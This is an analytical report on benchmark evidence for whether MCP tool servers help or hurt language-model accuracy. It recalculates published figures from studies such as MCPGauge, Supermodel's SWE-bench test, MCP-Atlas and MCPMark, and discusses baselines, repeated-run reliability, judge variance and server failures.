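For example, if a margin of −0.2 moves by +0.5, the answer becomes correct. If the coin toss reverses the movement, the margin becomes −0.7 and the answer stays wrong. A method passes if the number of answers it fixes is above the 95 percent range from random directions and the number it breaks is not above the corresponding range.

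Accuracy rose in about half of the 105 combinations of method, model and dataset, but only 24 combinations passed. Explanations by a stronger model passed most often, in 8 of 21 cases, compared with 4 of 21 for blank space. The table shows three results on MedQA, with the average for random directions in brackets.

| Model and added text | Accuracy | Answers fixed | Answers broken | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
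| OLMo 1B, blank space | 21.2%, then 24.7% | 18.8% (9.0%) | 15.3% (7.3%) | No |
| Gemma 4B, stronger model's explanation | 45.7%, then 55.0% | 14.1% (8.2%) | 4.7% (3.5%) | No |
| Gemma 27B, stronger model's explanation | 67.0%, then 73.9% | 9.7% (5.7%) | 2.8% (2.6%) | Yes |

OLMo started below the 25 percent that guessing would give on four-option questions, so reshuffling its answers raised its accuracy toward 25 percent. A significance test on accuracy would not reveal that the gain came from reshuffling, because the gain appears every time the experiment is repeated.

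Yu and colleagues also go too far in treating the 9-point gain in the second row as undirected. The text fixed three answers for every one it broke. Random directions would have produced about 4.7 of those points, and the explanation's content probably accounts for much of the rest. The method failed only because it also broke more answers than random directions would have.

The finding only partly applies to tools. A tool can return a fact that the model doesn't have, and reshuffling would almost never produce the right count of October's orders. Reshuffling is a bigger concern for multiple-choice questions, yes-or-no questions and problems that the model solves only some of the time. Yu and colleagues also didn't test reasoning models, and they compared the probabilities of fixed options instead of having the models write answers.

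Their test requires those probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. A team can instead add a third condition in which the tool returns uninformative text of the same length as the real results, like the placeholder in the earlier calculator test. If accuracy rises as much as it does with the real results, the information in them is probably not the cause. If accuracy falls, the cause is unclear, as it was in that test.

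### A checklist for reading a claim

- Did both conditions use the same model version, scaffolding, prompt and tasks?
- Did the model without the tool have everything that real users already have, such as web search?
- Did the developers tune the tool on the same tasks they used to test it?
- Do the logs confirm that the model called the tool?
- Does the result cover all tasks, or only those where the model called the tool?
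- How many answers did the tool fix, and how many did it break?
- How many different tasks were there, and does the claim come with a paired test or a confidence interval? A 3-point gain on 200 tasks is weak evidence.
- Is the gain in percentage points or relative to the starting score, and what was that score?
- Did a program, a person or a model score the answers, and did anyone check the scoring on known failures?
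- Could the model have found the answers online or in the files it received?
- Does the cost figure include failed runs?
- Can outsiders see the tasks, settings and transcripts?

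## Why tools raise scores on some datasets and lower them on others

In the federal data pilot, MCP servers raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy by 77 percentage points. In Supermodel's test on software bugs, a code-analysis server lowered the same model's success rate by 7.4 points. Since the model was the same, the difference must come from the tasks, the tools or how the testers ran the comparison. We can start separating these causes with the study that reports the broadest losses, because it covers the most datasets.

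### The MCPGauge accuracy experiment

Besides counting how often models call tools, Song and colleagues used MCPGauge to compare accuracy with and without MCP on 25 existing datasets in three domains:

- Knowledge comprehension has two datasets, in which the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a video caption (ActivityNet) or a how-to article (WikiHow).
- General reasoning has 21 datasets, including US college and law school entrance tests, China's university entrance exam (Gaokao), and questions on law, logic and mathematics.
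- Code generation has two datasets of short Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP, where a program must pass a set of tests.

The six models could use 30 official MCP tool suites, including web search, Wikipedia, the calculation service Wolfram Alpha and the programming forum Stack Overflow. Song and colleagues added an instruction to call the tools and analyzed only the runs in which the model called them. The table shows five of the results, listing the score without tools first and then the score with them.

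| Model | ActivityNet | Gaokao | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.80 / 0.79 | 0.77 / 0.79 | 0.39 / 0.65 | 0.92 / 0.91 | 0.78 / 0.80 |
| Claude-4 | 0.86 / 0.82 | 0.85 / 0.79 | 0.70 / 0.60 | 0.92 / 0.86 | 0.79 / 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.77 / 0.78 | 0.85 / 0.78 | 0.58 / 0.59 | 0.88 / 0.86 | 0.74 / 0.72 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.76 / 0.70 | 0.80 / 0.62 | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.82 / 0.61 | 0.79 / 0.38 |
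| Llama-4 | 0.72 / 0.73 | 0.64 / 0.59 | 0.72 / 0.55 | 0.79 / 0.59 | 0.75 / 0.62 |
| Mistral-3 | 0.74 / 0.81 | 0.81 / 0.65 | 0.58 / 0.59 | 0.86 / 0.81 | 0.64 / 0.53 |

Of these 30 comparisons, 22 show a loss and 8 a gain. The results range from a 26-point gain for GPT-4 on MATH, a set of competition problems, to a 41-point loss for Qwen-2.5 on MBPP.

Song and colleagues summarize the experiment as an average decline of 9.5 percent. This is the mean of the average declines in the three domains:

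(1.4 + 10.2 + 17.0) / 3 ≈ 9.5

The two coding datasets therefore carry as much weight as the 21 reasoning datasets. The figure is also a relative change. In percentage points, the coding scores fell by an average of 11.

The coding average also contains mistakes. For Qwen-2.5, Song and colleagues report a coding loss of 48.1 percent, but the scores give a smaller one:

- HumanEval: 0.61 / 0.82 − 1 ≈ −25.6%
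- MBPP: 0.38 / 0.79 − 1 ≈ −51.9%
- Average: about −39%

The 48.1 percent reported as Qwen's loss on MBPP is the share of its score that remained (0.38 / 0.79), possibly because the two shares were confused. Recalculating also changes the coding losses of some other models, from 22.2 to 11.5 percent for Mistral-3 and from 18.4 to 21.3 percent for Llama-4. The recalculated average coding loss across all six models is about 14 percent, which reduces the overall decline from 9.5 to about 8.5 percent. Qwen accounts for much of the remaining decline, since the other five models lost an average of 9 percent on coding.

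Small differences in the table are weak evidence that tools helped or hurt. The study made about 20,000 calls to models across six models, 25 datasets and two conditions. That is at most 67 calls per score on average, and a run with tools needs more than one call. Some datasets may have had more questions than others, but with 67 questions in each condition, a 10-point difference could easily be chance. The 26-point gain and the 41-point loss are too large to be explained by chance.

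### What the tools cost in MCPGauge

Song and colleagues report that MCP multiplied the number of input tokens by between 3.25 and 236.5. The lower figure should be 4.25. GPT-4 used 0.04 million tokens on knowledge comprehension without MCP and 0.17 million with it:

- Ratio: 0.17 / 0.04 = 4.25
- Increase: (0.17 − 0.04) / 0.04 = 3.25

The upper figure, 236.5, is a ratio, so the stated range mixes two different measures. It is also less exact than it looks. It comes from dividing 9.46 million by a number rounded to 0.04 million, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 210 to 270.

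Adding tools raised total input across all models and domains from 4.3 million tokens to 221 million, about 51 times as many. Song and colleagues describe the extra tokens as retrieved context, but they do not separate tool results from tool schemas. The study made about 20,000 calls in total, so the calls with tools must have averaged at least 11,000 input tokens. The schemas for 30 tool suites could take up that many tokens before any tool returned a result.

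The ratios are also large because the questions are short. A model that answers a multiple-choice question directly reads perhaps a few hundred tokens, so almost any tool multiplies the total. A coding agent already reads many files, and a server can reduce the number of tokens it uses, as happened in Supermodel's test.

### Does retrieved text interfere with reasoning?

Song and colleagues say accuracy fell because retrieved text introduced noise or conflicting signals that disrupted the models' reasoning. This is plausible, since other tests have shown that irrelevant text can change answers. But their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the text, which would require a run where the model followed the same calling procedure and received an empty or irrelevant result. When Zhang, Xiong and colleagues included a run with an empty placeholder, GPT-4.1 mini lost 42 points without any retrieved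 text.

The token counts do not fit the explanation well either. If more text caused more interference, the models that processed the most text should have had the largest drops in score.

| Model | Input tokens on coding with MCP | Recalculated change in coding score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-4 | 14.9 million | −10.9% |
| GPT-4 | 8.2 million | +0.7% |
| Llama-4 | 7.7 million | −21.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7.1 million | −2.5% |
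| Mistral-3 | 6.7 million | −11.5% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 3.8 million | −38.8% |

Qwen-2.5 read the least text and lost by far the most. The totals are only a rough guide, because a model with fewer analyzed runs would also have a lower total, and a little misleading text can do more damage than a lot of harmless text. Still, Qwen's loss looks more like a failure to work with tools at all. Its score fell from 0.79 to 0.38 on the same problems, so with tools it must have failed at least 52 percent of those it had solved alone. Song and colleagues do not describe how those answers failed. The model might, for example, have ended with a summary of its search instead of a program, which would fail every test even if the model was not confused about the algorithm.

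The choice of datasets made losses likely. Few of the questions required a fact that the models lacked. Choosing how a video caption continues takes common sense, a logic puzzle contains everything needed to solve it, and a short programming problem states what the program should do. Scores without tools were often above 0.75, so there were more right answers that tools could change to wrong ones than wrong answers they could correct. On WikiHow, where scores without tools ranged from 0.91 to 0.99, five models did worse with tools and one did the same.

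Looking up a rule could help with law questions, but only GPT-4 of the six models improved on them, from 0.60 to 0.65. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 0.80 to 0.65. A lack of facts to look up therefore doesn't fully explain why tools fail to raise some scores, unless the search tools were poor at finding Chinese law, which these questions test.

The instruction to call tools also affects scores. Song and colleagues conclude that models cannot yet make good use of MCP "in an autonomous manner", but the models in this experiment did not choose whether to make a call. Forcing calls can spoil answers that a model would otherwise get right, as compulsory search did in Wu and colleagues' test. The result is a fair warning to developers who put "always use the tools" in a prompt, but it is weaker evidence about assistants that decide for themselves when to use them.

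Analyzing only the runs with a call creates a further problem, because Song and colleagues do not make clear whether the scores without tools cover the same questions. The token counts suggest that those scores cover every question. Without MCP, GPT-4 used 0.60 million tokens on reasoning and Llama-4 used 0.66 million, although in the calling test GPT-4 obeyed a first instruction to use a tool only 11 percent of the time and Llama-4 always did. If the scores without tools covered only questions with a call, GPT-4's total should have been far smaller, unless it called tools much more often on exam questions.

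If the two sets of questions do differ, even GPT-4's gain on MATH is uncertain. GPT-4 may have called Wolfram Alpha mainly on problems that reduce to a standard calculation. If those problems are easier than the rest, its score on them would be higher whether or not the tool helped. It is also plausible that the tool did help, because GPT-4 started with the lowest MATH score of the six and Wolfram Alpha calculates exactly.

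The losses are probably real under the test's conditions, since HumanEval scores fell for all six models. The models dated from 2025 or earlier and had to call tools, and most of the questions were self-contained. Newer models may tolerate irrelevant text better on average, as GPT-5.5 did when Zhang, Koyejo and Yang gave it random letters.

### A code-analysis server on 500 software bugs

Supermodel's test avoids several of these problems. The agent, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4, attempted each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified once with the server and once without it, and the results cover all of them. The tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. *mcpbr* (2026), a preprint by Grey Newell of the Georgia Institute of Technology, reports the same results and is named after the program that ran the test.

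The preprint's abstract refers only to "a code graph analysis MCP server", but Supermodel says the server was its own. A company has little reason to exaggerate a loss caused by its own product, although Supermodel was also promoting mcpbr as a way to test servers. In Supermodel Tools' *everyone is benchmarking mcp servers wrong*, the company calls the server experimental and says it later used records from the test to redesign the tools.

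Accuracy fell from 49.8 to 42.4 percent, but not because the agent ignored the server or because calls failed. The agent used the server's two tools on every task, and no call returned an error. Its behavior changed in other ways:

| | Without the server | With the server |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls of all kinds | 22,745 | 13,129 |
| Calls to the server | – | 1,325 |
| Tokens | 3.01 million | 2.59 million |
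| Average time per task | 231 s | 258 s |

Supermodel's explanation is that the agent relied on the server's analysis and searched less on its own, so when the analysis was incomplete, it missed solutions that patient searching would have found. The 42 percent drop in tool calls is consistent with this, but the company did not test the explanation, for instance by telling the agent to keep searching after consulting the server.

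The time limit is another possible explanation. Each run had to finish within 300 seconds, and the server raised the average time from 231 to 258 seconds. Slower runs may therefore have been cut off before the agent finished its fix, which would reduce both tool calls and solved tasks. Supermodel does not report how many runs reached the limit. Repeating the failed tasks with a longer limit would show how much of the loss came from the delay.

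The paired results allow a calculation of when such a server would pay off. It fixed 18 of the 251 tasks that the agent failed alone (7.2 percent) and broke 55 of the 249 that it solved alone (22.1 percent). By the break-even formula used earlier:

0.072 / (0.221 + 0.072) ≈ 0.25

At those rates, the server would improve accuracy only on sets of tasks where the agent alone solves fewer than about a quarter. Each condition ran only once, so some of the 73 changes would have happened without the server, and both rates are probably too high.

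Results also differed between projects:

| Project | Tasks | Solved without the server | Solved with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| django | 231 | 77 | 65 |
| sympy | 75 | 59 | 49 |
| sphinx | 44 | 22 | 21 |
| astropy | 22 | 11 | 11 |
| pytest | 19 | 14 | 9 |
| pylint | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| requests | 8 | 7 | 4 |

Supermodel suggests that static analysis, which examines code without running it, works better on clearly organized projects than on complex, dynamic ones. The data support this only weakly. A rough chi-squared test of the differences between ten projects gives a *p* of about 0.05. More than half of the variation comes from pytest and requests, which have only 27 tasks between them, and the gain on pylint is a single task.

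The preprint's abstract says the server helped on one project and hurt on ten. But the company's figures show that it hurt on eight of the ten largest projects, and the other two projects lost one task between them, so it hurt on nine at most.

A similar server had the opposite effect on different tasks. In *CodeCompass* (2026), the map of links between files helped the agent only when keyword search could not find the necessary files. SWE-bench Verified does not select for tasks with such hidden links, so keyword search may be enough for most of them. This comparison is only suggestive, because finding the right files is easier than fixing the bug.

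Models have also improved greatly since this test. R&D World (2026) lists a score of 95.5 percent on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Mythos 5, so a server could add at most 4.5 points. Some of the remaining failures may come from faults in the tasks, since Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Testing a code-analysis server on a current model would require harder tasks.

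### Athena: a gain without a proper baseline

*Integrating External Tools with Large Language Models (LLM) to Improve Accuracy* (Niketan and Batatia, 2025) reports large gains on exam questions, the kind of task on which MCPGauge mostly found losses. Its system, Athena, gave a model access to Wolfram Alpha, Google search, a library of research papers, weather data and a calendar. Athena was tested on 100 mathematics and 100 science questions from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exams.

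| System | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Athena, with tools | 83% | 88% |
| LLaMA-Large | 67% | 79% |
| Mistral-Large | 57% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 77% |
| Phi-Large | 47% | 66% |
| GPT-3.5 | 36% | 56% |

Niketan and Batatia attribute most of the mathematics gain to calculation tools, but they do not say which model Athena used, and they did not run that model without tools. The 16-point lead over LLaMA-Large could come from the tools, a better model or both. They also do not report how many questions Athena answered with each tool.

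The answer format may have put the other models at a disadvantage. The prompt asked for a short JSON object that began with the letter of the chosen option, so a model that followed the format literally would choose an answer before working through the question. Athena could make several rounds of tool calls first, and some of its lead may come from these extra steps. Its search tool could also have found some of the answers, since MMLU questions are widely available online.

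The result could still reflect a real benefit from calculation. Athena's lead was larger in mathematics than in science, where more questions depend on recalling facts. To confirm the benefit, someone would have to run Athena's model on the same 200 questions with no tools and then with only Wolfram Alpha, letting it work through each problem both times.

### Current models on the same exams

AI companies now often publish scores for the same model with and without tools. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions in dozens of subjects, written to be hard for specialists and difficult to answer with a quick web search. R&D World collected these scores from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own documents:

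| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points | Net share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 | 16% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 | 13% |

All four models scored higher with tools, which we would not have expected from any of the MCPGauge averages. Models that were stronger alone gained fewer points, but the tools removed 13 to 18 percent of each model's errors. The stronger models therefore gained less in large part because they had fewer errors left to fix. The companies did not use identical setups, so comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows.

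Leaked answers are a particular risk on this exam. When testing Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam and had another model review every transcript. Anthropic counted an answer as wrong if the model was confirmed to have accessed a leaked one, according to its *System Card* (2026). These controls make it less likely that tools raise the score only by letting the model find leaked answers.

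Results vary much more across other comparisons in the September system card. In each of the following tests, the model received the same image or document whether or not it had tools. The tools were an image cropper and a sandbox containing the file and standard software libraries.

| Test | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chartography | 29.6% / 83.0% | 36.6% / 84.2% | 42.6% / 86.2% |
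| BenchCAD | 0.366 / 0.821 | 0.376 / 0.675 | 0.437 / 0.843 |
| GDP.pdf | 83.4% / 85.5% | 82.7% / 87.1% | 85.4% / 85.1% |

In Chartography, the model takes readings from 100 specialized charts, such as contour maps and wind roses. In BenchCAD, the model is given views of a mechanical part from several angles and writes code to construct it. The score is the overlap between the shape it builds and the correct one, where 1 is a perfect match. In GDP.pdf, the model answers professional questions about long documents, and the score is the share of an expert's criteria that the answer meets.

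The tools doubled Fable 5.1's score on Chartography without supplying any outside facts. A model can judge by eye roughly where a curve crosses a line, but with code it can enlarge the image and measure the position. In BenchCAD, the model can also inspect its part and correct it before submitting. Anthropic ran all of these tests at the model's maximum effort setting, so more thinking was not a substitute for the tools. It also found that working on the images with code can be much cheaper than additional reasoning.

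Tools hardly helped Fable 5.1 on GDP.pdf, where it already met 85 percent of the criteria without them. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored slightly higher with tools on ArXivMath, a set of 49 research-level mathematics problems, solving 93.9 percent compared with 91.3 percent without them. It attempted each problem four times, so 184 of 196 attempts were correct with tools and 179 without. A difference of five attempts on so few problems could be chance, and Anthropic cannot rule out that the training data included some of the answers.

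### What explains the spread

Arranged by size, the changes do not follow the score that the model achieved alone.

| Test and model | Score alone | What the tools could add | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal data, Claude Sonnet 4 | 18% | Figures the model could not reach | +77 |
| Chartography, Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.6% | Exact measurement | +43.6 |
| MATH, GPT-4 | 39% | Exact calculation, web search | +26 |
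| Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | Specialist facts, calculation | +10.8 |
| GDP.pdf, Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.4% | A closer look at supplied pages | −0.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.8% | An analysis of code the agent could already read | −7.4 |
| MBPP, Qwen-2.5 | 79% | Web pages about programming | −41 |

The explanation with the strongest direct evidence is that tools raise scores by supplying information the model lacks. In the federal data pilot, better wording barely helped ChatGPT, but pasting in the data was enough to make its answers correct. TogoMCP's gain also supports this explanation, since its questions deliberately excluded facts that a model could know from training. Chartography shows that a tool can also help when the model has all the information but cannot extract what it needs.

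A model that already gets 95 percent of its answers right cannot gain more than 5 points. Models with more room to improve may also gain more. Wu and colleagues' test offers some evidence for this, since compulsory search improved many of GPT-OSS-120B's weaker answers and made many of its good ones worse. Some of that would have happened on any second attempt, because unusually poor answers tend to improve and unusually good ones tend to get worse. The pattern on Humanity's Last Exam also fits, but it comes from comparing different models. More room does not always lead to a gain, since Claude Sonnet 4 had 50 points of room on SWE-bench Verified and still lost accuracy.

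The difference between how search and computation affect scores is mostly inferred. The largest gains on exams and images came with calculation or measurement, while search added text that the models often did not need. But MCPGauge offered both kinds of tool at once, and Song and colleagues do not report which one the models used on each dataset. Athena and the tests on Humanity's Last Exam also combined them. Megagon Labs' study of a code interpreter isolated computation and found that accuracy rose on average but not for every model. A direct test would give one model the same questions with search alone and with a calculator alone.

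Luo and colleagues measured the effect of server quality directly. Their best and worst search servers were more than 50 points apart, a wider gap than most of those between having tools and having none. The form of the data can also matter. On OfficeQA Pro, the questions about Treasury bulletins, Databricks recorded 57.9 percent for Claude Fable 5 when it read the documents as images. Anthropic recorded 67.1 percent for Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model, when it used extracted text. The two companies' scaffolding also differed, so the text may not account for the full 9 points. Poor quality is only one possible cause of the loss with Supermodel's server, because the company has not published a matching test of the redesigned version.

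BenchCAD provides unusually clean evidence about the model's skill with tools. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 scored almost the same unaided, at 0.366 and 0.376. With the same tools on the same tasks, Opus 5 reached 0.821 and Fable 5 only 0.675. Neither missing information nor room for improvement can explain that gap. On Chartography, tools instead narrowed the spread between models from 13 points to about 3. In MCPGauge, the effect of tools on MBPP scores ranged from a gain of 2 points to a loss of 41 depending on the model, but the models may have differed in which problems they called tools on.

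These factors also interact, and few experiments have varied two of them together. A useful experiment would test a model on questions it reliably gets right and questions it reliably gets wrong, using a good server, a poor server and a placeholder. If the good server corrected many wrong answers and caused few new errors, while the placeholder caused as many new errors as the poor server, the calling procedure would be the main cause of the losses. If only the poor server caused new errors, the cause would be the text it returned, as Song and colleagues proposed.

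## Testing long tasks and repeated runs

Most of the comparisons so far used one run of each task, and many of the tasks needed only a few tool calls. Before leaving an assistant to do long jobs unattended, a team also needs to know whether it can finish tasks that take dozens of calls, and whether it will succeed each time it repeats them. Several benchmarks built on MCP servers test long tasks, and repeated runs on one of them show how consistent the models are.

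### Why a single call says little

*MCP-AgentBench*, by Guo, Xu and colleagues, has 600 questions in six groups of 100. In the simplest group, the model needs one call to one server. In the hardest, it needs a sequence of calls to several servers, with later calls depending on earlier results.

| Model | One call, one server | Sequence of calls, several servers |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 63% | 59% |
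| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61% | 54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63% | 52% |
| o3-mini | 64% | 44% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 59% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 15% |

The first five models differ by no more than five points on single calls but by as much as 33 on sequences, so a single-call test would have been almost useless for choosing between them for longer work.

Some of the drop occurs because small failure rates add up over many calls. But long tasks also require skills that a single call hardly tests, such as planning the steps and noticing that part of a request is still unfinished. *MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) scored the calls and the finished work separately. About 91 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's calls ran without an error, but a model judge gave its work 0.26 out of 1 for fulfilling the task. For GPT-5, the figures were 99 percent and 0.68.

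In *MCP-Atlas*, Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) used a language model to diagnose about 6,900 failures by 20 models. Faulty, missing or badly chosen tool calls and failed recovery from errors accounted for 37 percent. In the other 63 percent, the tested model typically stopped too early, misunderstood the task or combined the results wrongly. Reducing one of these faults can expose another. Claude Opus 4.6 stopped too early on about 8 percent of all tasks, while its successor, Opus 4.7, did so on less than 1 percent. But the share of tasks with wrongly combined results rose from about 2 to 5 percent, so the overall failure rate fell only from 23 to 21 percent.

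### How the benchmarks build and score tasks

These benchmarks measure whether a model can use tools, but they don't compare its performance with and without them. Scale AI designs the MCP-Atlas tasks so that a model cannot answer them from memory, so a model without tools should score close to zero. A high score therefore doesn't show that the online shop needs an order server, and the shop still has to run its own paired comparison to find out.

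MCP-Bench has 104 tasks on 28 servers with 250 tools, and Felendler and colleagues took the tasks for their code experiment from it. A language model, o4-mini, created the tasks in four steps:

1. It looked for tools whose outputs could serve as inputs to other tools.
2. It wrote a task around each chain of tools.
3. It discarded tasks that scored poorly for solvability or usefulness.
4. It rewrote the rest as vaguer requests that do not name the tools or steps.

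People then inspected the tasks. Each one also comes with ten irrelevant servers, which add more than 100 tools to the catalogue.

In one task, the model must explain why melanomas with a particular mutation resist treatment, and find the five most influential papers of the past year and the trials now recruiting patients. The right answer changes over time and partly depends on judgment, so a script cannot easily check it. Instead, o4-mini grades the work on six scales, after a program checks that each call names a real tool, fits its schema and runs. OpenAI models got the three highest overall scores, but o4-mini is also an OpenAI model, and the ranking alone does not show whether it favored them.

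The questions in MCP-AgentBench have reference answers, which makes judging easier. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, marks each answer as pass or fail. Its verdicts matched the majority verdict of three human experts on 55 of 60 answers, although all 60 came from one model. The 33 servers keep no information between questions, so the test provides little evidence about tasks that change records.

*MCPMark* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested such changes. Its 127 tasks involve files, the workspace application Notion, GitHub, a PostgreSQL database and a web browser. Each task starts from a prepared state, such as a database with realistic tables. When the agent stops, a script checks the end state, and the environment then resets. Experts spent three to five hours on each task. They also altered the end state by hand to confirm that the script could tell success from failure.

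A script usually checks a fixed end state more accurately than a judge does, but it covers only what its author thought to include. A script that confirms an order is marked as shipped will not detect that the agent also emailed the warehouse twice. A judge that reads only the final answer can miss that error too, but it can grade answers to open-ended questions.

The choice of judge also affects the scores. Bandi and colleagues had three models judge every answer in MCP-Atlas. The average pass rate ranged from 62.3 to 65.4 percent across the judges, and the scores of individual tested models varied by 2.1 to 4.6 points. Claude Opus 4.7 came second, third or fifth depending on the judge, so a lead of two or three points on this benchmark is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

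### One task from start to finish

MCP-Atlas has 1,000 tasks on 36 servers with 220 tools. In one of them, a user asks for the abstract of a 2024 paper by Jane Castleman on advertising controls. The user also wants the date and locality of "our campaign with the biggest engagement rate" among those started between 2015 and 2023. The model sees twelve tools, of which it needs three:

1. It searches a library of research papers and retrieves the abstract.
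2. It searches Notion for "advertising" and finds the company's campaign database.
3. It queries the database for campaigns in the right period, with their engagement rates, start dates and localities.

The request is easy to get wrong because three campaigns tie for first place at 15 percent. The reference answer has five claims: the paper's title, its abstract, the tie, the three start dates and the three localities. A judge scores each claim 1, 0.5 or 0, and the task passes if the average is at least 0.75.

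An older model, GLM 4.5, found the paper but looked for the campaigns in an unrelated store of notes about a construction company. It told the user it could not find them and scored 2 out of 5. GPT-5 queried the right database, named the campaign that started first, listed the other two in a note, and earned full marks.

The pass mark is fairly lenient. An answer with all three localities wrong but everything else right would score 0.8 and pass. Under the judge's instructions, numbers within 5 percent of the reference also generally count as correct. If the shop's database returned 212 late orders and the model reported 221, the error would be 4.2 percent and the answer could still pass. A team that requires exact counts would need a stricter rule.

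### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Early scores were low, especially where a script checked the end state. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025) introduced Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 long tasks across 32 applications. Claude Sonnet 4 took an average of 26.8 rounds of tool calls per task.

| Benchmark | Who or what scores the work | Best 2025 score |
|---|---|---|
| MCP-Bench | Program and model judge | GPT-5, 0.749 out of 1 |
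| MCP-AgentBench | Model judge with reference answers | Qwen3 235B, 64.7% |
| MCPMark | Script | GPT-5, 52.6% |
| Toolathlon | Script | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 38.6% |

The first row is an average grade, not the percentage of tasks completed. The scores also depend on the scaffolding. Qwen3 scored 64.7 percent when it alternated between written reasoning and actions, as in ReAct. With its built-in function calling, it scored 40.2 percent, often failing because it ended the task without making a necessary call.

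Scores have since risen a great deal. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 59.9 percent on Toolathlon. In Scale AI's MCP-Atlas ranking in late October 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was first with 88.1 percent, followed by Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, with 87.2 percent and Claude Opus 5 with 85.8 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 81.8 percent. The margins of error are about two points, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

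Part of the apparent rise on MCP-Atlas comes from a change to the test. In April 2026, Scale AI upgraded the judge, added retries for temporary tool errors and replaced a limit of 20 turns with one of 100 tool calls. Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 54.1 percent under the original method to 70.3 percent under the new one. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 62.3 to 69.8 percent, so Gemini moved ahead of it. A fair comparison over time uses only scores from the new method. On that basis, the best score rose from about 70 percent for these two 2025 models to 88 percent.

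### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Suppose a task has a chance *p* of success on each run, and the runs are independent. Over *k* runs, the two chances are:

- Success on every run: *p*ᵏ
- Success on at least one run: 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Researchers average these over all tasks and call the results pass^k and pass@k. As *k* grows, pass^k falls and pass@k rises. The table compares two assistants that both score 90 percent on a single run.

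| Assistant | One run | At least one of eight | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | 90% | over 99.9% | 43% |
| Always succeeds on 90% of tasks, never on the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Suppose the shop's assistant sends the manager a report on late orders every Monday. If its failures are random, each report has a one in ten chance of being wrong, and the chance of eight correct reports in a row is 43 percent. Nobody can predict which reports will be wrong, so someone has to check them all. When the check finds an error, running the task again will usually fix it.

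If the same tasks fail every time, running them again doesn't help, but testing can identify them. The shop could then give those tasks to a person or repair the tool, and check the other tasks less often. This works only while the model, the server and the type of data stay the same.

Real agents are somewhere between the two. Wu and colleagues ran each MCPMark task four times.

| Model | One run | At least one of four | All four |
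|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.6% | 68.5% | 33.9% |
| Grok 4 | 31.7% | 44.9% | 18.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.2% | 44.9% | 12.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 27.4% | 45.7% | 9.4% |

GPT-5's percentages mean that it completed 43 tasks on all four runs, 40 on none and 44 on only some. On those 44, it succeeded in 54 percent of runs. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, it would have completed only about 8 percent of them on all four runs.

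The kind of work with the higher single-run score can also be the less dependable one. GPT-5 completed 48 percent of GitHub tasks and 43 percent of browser tasks on an average run, but it completed only 4 of 23 GitHub tasks on all four runs, compared with 9 of 25 browser tasks. GPT-5 completed all 21 PostgreSQL tasks, the closest to the shop's work, at least once, so a demonstration of the best of four attempts at each task would have shown no failures. However, GPT-5 completed only 10 of those tasks on all four runs.

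Newer models are more consistent, at least on some coding tasks. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular web framework, reports that Claude Fable 5.1 passed 58 of 63 runs on 21 coding tasks (three runs per task) and passed 20 of the tasks at least once. The task it never passed accounts for three of the five failures, and the other two must have fallen on one or two tasks. Fable 5.1 therefore passed 18 or 19 tasks (86 to 90 percent) on all three runs, only slightly below its single-run rate of 92 percent. These tasks did not test MCP, and 21 tasks are too few to predict its consistency on other work.

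A few repeated runs can reveal that a task is unreliable, but passing them all doesn't prove that it is reliable. A task that succeeds only 69 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of passing eight runs in a row. To be 95 percent confident that a task succeeds at least 99 percent of the time, the shop would need about 300 runs without a failure.

### Slow, failing and changing servers

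MCP-Atlas runs its tasks on real services, so agents encounter rate limits, temporary errors and changes in data formats. Failure to recover from an error accounted for 10.3 percent of the diagnosed failures, or about 3.6 percent of all runs. Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than 1 percent of all tasks this way, while GLM-4.7 lost about 8 percent. These figures probably also include errors caused by the arguments the model passed to its tools, so they do not isolate server faults.

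Benchmarks probably understate how often servers fail in ordinary use. Guo and colleagues started with 369 candidate servers and kept 33, partly because they required servers to run stably. Bandi and colleagues also selected for stability. Neither benchmark includes deliberate server failures, which would be the direct way to measure how much an outage reduces accuracy.

Slow servers can add more to the length of a task than a slow model does. In MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.4 took an average of 130 seconds per task and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini took 135. Bandi and colleagues attribute this to the time spent waiting for tool calls. Switching to a smaller model may therefore save no time on a task with many calls. If a task has a time limit, a delay can also make it fail, as may have happened in Supermodel's test.

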